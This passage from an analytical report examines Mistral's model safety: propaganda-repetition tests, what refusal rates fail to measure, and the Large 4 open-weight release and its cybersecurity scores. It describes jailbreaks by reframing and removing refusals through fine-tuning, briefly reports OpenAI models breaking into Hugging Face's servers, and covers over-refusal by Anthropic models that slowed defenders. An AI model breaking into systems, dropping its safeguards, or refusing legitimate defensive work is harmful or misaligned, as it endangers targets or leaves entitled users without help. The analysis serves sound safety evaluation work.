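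The results call for some caution because the judge was an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's models took the top places. An AI judge may favour answers written in its own style. Disinformation specialists at Propastop, an Estonian group, checked the judge's work, which makes a large bias less likely, and models from Nvidia and Alibaba also did well. Another reason for caution is that a government-funded body decided what counts as propaganda. That is uncontroversial for the stolen children, but another theme is whether NATO broke a promise not to expand eastwards, and historians disagree about what Western leaders told Moscow in 1990.

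Outsiders can check much of this. The Institute of the Estonian Language's public leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, links to the method and to each model's detailed results, which anyone can download. But Enkrypt reasonably withheld nearly all of its prompts and answers because they were dangerous.

The institute's director, Arvi Tavast, said that commercial models seemed more robust than open-source ones and that he had expected better from Mistral. But open weights can't fully explain the difference, because Nvidia's Nemotron 3, an open-weight model, finished near the top.

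Mistral replied that the institute had tested its "raw" models, before customers adapt them, and that its Vibe Work product has filters to block questionable sources. The first point is fair, since a ministry can give a model better instructions. But the filters would not have changed this result, because the models had no web search during the test and were repeating what they had learned in training.

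Mistral's finished product, the chatbot then still called Le Chat, also did badly when NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested it in April 2026. Desmarais reports that it repeated false claims 50% of the time in English and 56.6% of the time in French. NewsGuard thinks the likely cause is a Russian network of about 370 websites that seems designed to flood search engines and chatbots with propaganda. The Decoder cites another NewsGuard study that found a lower rate for Mistral, about 37%, so the figure depends on the test.

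This differs somewhat from Mensch's worry that the owners of AI assistants could steer public opinion. An outside government that fills the web with articles can reach the users of many assistants at once without owning any of them. Trabucchi stresses that the Estonian test doesn't show that Mistral intended to spread disinformation, or that the company is under foreign influence. But users who get a false account of the war in Ukraine are misinformed whether or not Mistral intended it.

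Mistral's customers include French ministries and armed forces, where officials may use its models to summarise the news or prepare a briefing. A false claim in that work could do more damage than one in a casual chat, so the small size of Mistral's consumer business, which Mensch gives as a reason not to worry, is not enough to dismiss the concern.

I think this result counts against Mistral more than its low scores on some of the other tests. Mistral's leaders regard the extreme risks as fiction, so it would be unsurprising if the company spent little effort on training its models to refuse virology requests. But they say they consider mass influence a real danger, and Mistral still did worse than three-quarters of the field. Its poor scores across so many subjects are more likely because it puts less work into safety training than its rivals do, rather than because it has different priorities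 about which dangers matter.

### Refusals and real help

All the tests of harmful requests support the fairly firm conclusion that Mistral's models are easier to prompt into answering than most of their rivals. Hardly any of these tests examine whether the models would help anyone cause a catastrophe.

An answer has to be correct to be dangerous, so a model that refuses more questions can still give an attacker more help. Suppose one model answers 95 out of 100 questions about a weapon and gets 10% of those answers right, for about 10 correct answers. A second model refuses 80 of the questions but gets 80% of the other 20 right, for 16 correct answers. The second model would look far safer in a test that only counted refusals.

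Enkrypt described many of Pixtral's CBRN answers as highly detailed, and its reviewers considered their quality and relevance. But Enkrypt doesn't describe any check by weapons specialists on whether the instructions would work. Language models can easily produce detailed instructions that are wrong, and an amateur who followed them might waste months or harm only themselves. Even correct answers may add little if the same information is in a textbook, and most of the difficulty in making a biological weapon is practical work that a page of text doesn't teach.

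The virology score has the same limitation. The questions were hard enough to be useful to an expert, and Large 3 tried to answer all of them, but the score doesn't measure how many it got right. Researchers could find out by marking the answers. A human uplift trial would be a stronger test, but no such trial of a Mistral model is publicly known.

The difference between refusing to answer and being unable to answer correctly matters even more for open-weight models, because users can download them and train away their refusals. If someone did this to the second model in the example, it would answer all 100 questions and get 80 right, while the first model would still get only about 10 right. Mistral's open models could therefore be dangerous even if they had scored perfectly on every refusal test, and their bad scores don't prove that they are dangerous.

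Most people can't or won't retrain a model, and weak refusals do matter for them. They include an upset teenager who asks a chatbot about explosives, and an abuser who wants ways to approach a child and doesn't need expert knowledge to do terrible harm. For child exploitation, producing the text can itself be the harm, so Enkrypt's rates are much more direct evidence of harm there than for nerve agents.

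Testing for catastrophic ability would mean removing a model's refusals, asking specialists to grade its answers, and comparing the results with what people can already find without the model. This kind of testing is easiest in cybersecurity, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Cybersecurity is also the field where Mistral has been most eager to publish its scores, since customers will pay for a model that is good at it.

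## The release of Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4, its most capable model, on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. The preview ran only on Mistral's own servers, so during those 23 days the company could still have changed the model or withheld it if testers had found something dangerous.

### From preview to download

Large 4 has about a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. It can take in up to a million tokens at a time, about four times as many as Large 3, according to Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), a check of Mistral's launch claims.

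Mistral announced the release date before the terms. Le Recul found that on 9 October Mistral's documentation still listed the weights and the licence as "coming soon", and its catalogue labelled the model simply "OPEN". Large 3 had been released under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use. Large 4 was eventually released under Mistral's own version of the permissive MIT licence. *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак* (Antipov, 2026) explains that people may retrain the model and use it commercially, but a company that offers it as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral.

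That condition presumably exists to protect Mistral's revenue, but it could also help with safety. Few people can run a trillion-parameter model themselves, so many will use a hosting company, and Mistral could require those companies to run filters and report abuse. Mistral does not appear to have said whether it requires this.

*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral also published a smaller version that runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips. This version is quantised, meaning it stores each weight less precisely. A trillion weights take about two terabytes at 16 bits per weight and about half a terabyte at 4 bits. Four of these chips cost far more than most hobbyists can afford, but companies rent them out, so a criminal group with some money could run Large 4 in private.

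### What Mistral did in the 23 days

The preview had some form of moderation, since the outside testers got a less moderated version. Mistral does not appear to have described what the moderation blocked.

Mistral had promised red teaming, but its later account of the testing is closer to customer feedback. In its October 29 announcement, Mistral said it had worked with cybersecurity companies to test the model's strengths in reproducing and patching flaws. It quoted Booz Allen, an American consultancy, which found that Large 4 matched other leading models at spotting flaws in source code and did so cheaply. *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets Cybersecurity Users* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, adds that testing with governments and companies had helped improve the model's performance. Stanciuc reports that Mistral added two faster modes because testers wanted more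 control over how long the model thinks.

All of this is useful product development. But red teamers are supposed to report failures, such as harmful tasks the model completed, and Mistral does not seem to have published any. It also doesn't seem to have said how many people tested the model, for how long, or what they tried.

Meanwhile, Mistral gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%. Mistral reported "massive improvements" in coding and defensive cybersecurity. If this training began when the preview did, it ended about two days before the release, so the testers spent most of their time on versions weaker than the one Mistral published. The version from the end of October might have failed tests that an early October version passed. Mistral could have repeated the important tests on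 the final weights, but it has not publicly said that it did.

As of early December 2026, Mistral was not known to have published any tests of whether Large 4 could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or might escape human control. Nor was it known to have published tests on copies of the model with their refusals trained away. OpenAI ran tests of that kind on gpt-oss before releasing it. Mistral may have done this work and sent it to the EU's AI Office, which would expect such tests if Large 4 counts as a systemic-risk model.

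During the preview, Mistral could also see what people asked the model to do, and accounts of what it saw differ. According to Antipov, Mistral acknowledged that the model could help with real attacks, but said the model had refused the attempts on live targets that Mistral saw in its traffic. Maier writes that Mistral observed some misuse and was adjusting its guardrails. The accounts could both be right if the misuse consisted of requests that the model refused.

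### The 82% score

Mistral claimed that the preview scored 82% on a test of reproducing and fixing real software flaws, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the tasks.

The test appears to be CyberGym-E2E, part of a set run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It uses known memory-safety bugs in open-source programs, Stanciuc explains. These are mistakes in how a program handles the computer's memory, and some of them let an attacker crash the program or take it over. The model has to find the flaw, prove that it is real by reproducing it, and write a fix. Its score is the share of tasks it completes:

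score = share of tasks attempted × share of attempted tasks solved

A refusal counts as a failure because the flaw is still there afterwards. This makes sense for finding out which model will fix the flaw. But a model that attempts only 1% of the tasks can't score above 1%, however skilled it is, so the near-zero scores are almost no evidence of how well Opus 5.5 or Astra would do if they attempted the tasks.

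Other tests suggest that the leading American models would do well. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 41% for the released Large 4, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. The skills needed to work in a terminal overlap a good deal with those needed to find security flaws, though they aren't the same. The leading American models are probably more skilled than Large 4 and much more likely to refuse such tasks.

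Mistral's point about customers is fair, because a model that refuses gives very little help to a security team with an ordinary account. The 82% figure is misleading only if people take it to mean that Mistral has overtaken Anthropic and OpenAI at hacking.

The released version scored slightly lower, at 79%. The difference could be chance, or the extra training might have made the model a little more cautious. There is other evidence that Large 4 is good at this work. Mistral reports that the preview solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) concludes that revised tests by Artificial Analysis support the company's cybersecurity claims but also show weaknesses in programming.

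### Telling attackers from defenders

Mistral says Large 4 can help defenders while refusing to help attackers. Mistral found that the released model refused an average of 96.6% of the cyber-related prompts in three public collections of harmful requests, up from about 95% for the preview. Mistral's earlier model cards gave no refusal results, so publishing this figure is an improvement.

Defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. A program's maintainer needs to reproduce a flaw to be sure it is real, and someone who wants to break into the program needs to reproduce it too. The model's only evidence of who is asking is what the person writes. Test prompts written to be harmful tend to make the harm fairly obvious, but a real attacker can claim to be the maintainer.

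Earlier Mistral models did badly at this. In the small study from May, Medium 3.5 refused plain requests about as often as Mistral now says Large 4 does, but complied after a simple change of framing. Large 4 may be more resistant, but an average refusal rate is not enough to show it. Even at a 96.6% refusal rate, about one request in 29 gets through, and a person with a downloaded copy can try as often as they like without risking an account ban. Maier points out that the refusal figures also don't measure how the model behaves after someone removes its safety training by fine-tuning.

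According to Antipov, Mistral is preparing a variant of the model reserved for vetted business partners who do penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. Partners may use it only on their own systems or on those whose owners have explicitly agreed. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI ouvre à Orange Cyberdefense l'accès anticipé à une version spécialisée* (2026) reports that the security company Orange Cyberdefense has early access to a version for this kind of work.

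So Mistral itself seems to think some forms of Large 4 shouldn't go to everyone. How much this restriction achieves depends on how the variant differs from the public model. If it only refuses less, other people can get something similar by fine-tuning the published weights. If Mistral also trained it further on security work, other people would have to reproduce that training too, which is harder. Mistral does not appear to have explained which it is.

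### A model that nobody can cut off

Others besides Mistral have complained about refusals. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), published by Cisco's security research group Talos, describes safeguards that stop analysts from taking malware apart or understanding how an attack works. After each refusal, the analyst has to do the work by hand, possibly during a break-in.

The best example is the Hugging Face incident in July. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face staff tried to investigate with Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work, Nolan reports. They switched to an open model from China's Z.ai. Bianco says switching delayed the response, and that most organisations couldn't have switched at all, since few have Hugging Face's experience of running open models.

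Defenders can also lose all access to a closed model. In June, an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that once a model's weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access". This is a serious advantage for a European hospital or power company that relies on AI to monitor its network.

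But Mistral can't cut off attackers either, even a gang that uses Large 4 to break into that hospital.

There is already evidence that attackers use open models. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

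This rise began before Mistral published Large 4's weights, so Large 4 can't have started it. Since some of the attackers bought illicit access, keeping weights private would not have stopped them all. The finding that the attacks were not novel suggests that AI had so far made ordinary crime easier rather than making a new kind of catastrophe possible. Easier crime is still a threat to organisations with poor security, which used to be safe partly because nobody had time to attack them all.

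Bianco writes that after AI companies banned state-sponsored groups, the groups moved to models on their own machines. He takes this as proof that restrictions mainly hurt defenders. The move also suggests that bans from closed models hinder attackers enough to make them leave, and that bans are less effective when attackers have better open models to move to.

### How much Large 4 adds

Attackers already had several Chinese open models to choose from. The scores in this table come from charts that Mistral published with the weights. The Cyber Index is the set of tests that includes CyberGym-E2E. A dash means the charts had no figure.

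| Model | Cyber Index | CyberGym-E2E | Harmful cyber requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% | 76% | – |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 56% | 79% | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | 51% | 79% | 97% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 50% | 74% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 41% | – | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 36% | 29% | 87% |

Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but two Chinese models rank above it on Mistral's own chart of the Cyber Index. In its first announcement, Mistral made the narrower and more defensible claim that Large 4 led the open models developed outside China by a wide margin.

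Large 4's second-rank scores do, however, make its release less risky. An attacker who can already download DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gains little from a model that does about as well. Some defenders gain more, because a French ministry or a bank may be unwilling to run a Chinese model on its most sensitive systems. Stock warned that a developer could alter a model so that it leaks a company's secrets, and that China might restrict exports. He has a commercial interest in making this argument, but many security officers would share the worry. Criminals have less reason to care where a model comes from, so Large 4 probably expands cautious defenders' options more than attackers'.

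This is the best argument for the release, and it is fairly good, at least for cybersecurity, but it has gaps. The scores compare models as their developers released them, so a model that refuses some of the tasks may be more capable than its score suggests. GLM-5.3 scored far below its Flash version on CyberGym-E2E, and refusals may be part of the reason. Besides finding flaws, an agent carrying out a long break-in needs to code well, and Mistral calls Large 4 the best open model for coding, tied with GLM-5.3 on one index while using 47% fewer tokens per task. Using fewer tokens makes it cheaper to run, and low cost was part of the British agency's concern.

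The case also covers only dangers for which somebody has published results. Nobody outside Mistral can say whether Large 4 contains more knowledge about pathogens than the Chinese models do, because no comparison is public.

The case also gets weaker as Mistral catches up, and Mistral says its gains are accelerating, "with no signs of saturation".

### Restricted access at Anthropic

Anthropic handles the same problem by selling one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

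Mistral's plan looks similar, with a guarded model for everyone and a freer one for vetted partners. But the public can use Fable only on servers that Anthropic or its partners control, so users can't retrain it to behave like Mythos. People who download Large 4 can try to retrain it to behave like Mistral's freer model. Anthropic can also reverse a decision about an applicant, quickly tighten a safeguard or withdraw the model.

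Mistral is right to point out that Anthropic's system has drawbacks. An American company decides who counts as a defender, and the US government can overrule it, as it did in June. A small security team may not get through the application, or may need help before it does. Even Hugging Face, a well-known organisation, ran into refusals during an emergency.

Mistral combined the two approaches by giving vetted partners a 23-day head start to look for flaws in their own systems before it published the weights. Three weeks is short for organisations that may take months to install a fix. Mistral could have made the head start longer, or made its end depend on what the testers found, but it had already promised the weights by the end of the month. It has since said it is committed to "building the world's most capable models and releasing them openly". In Seoul it promised to hold back any model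 whose severe risks it could not bring below a threshold, so it may eventually have to choose between the two commitments.
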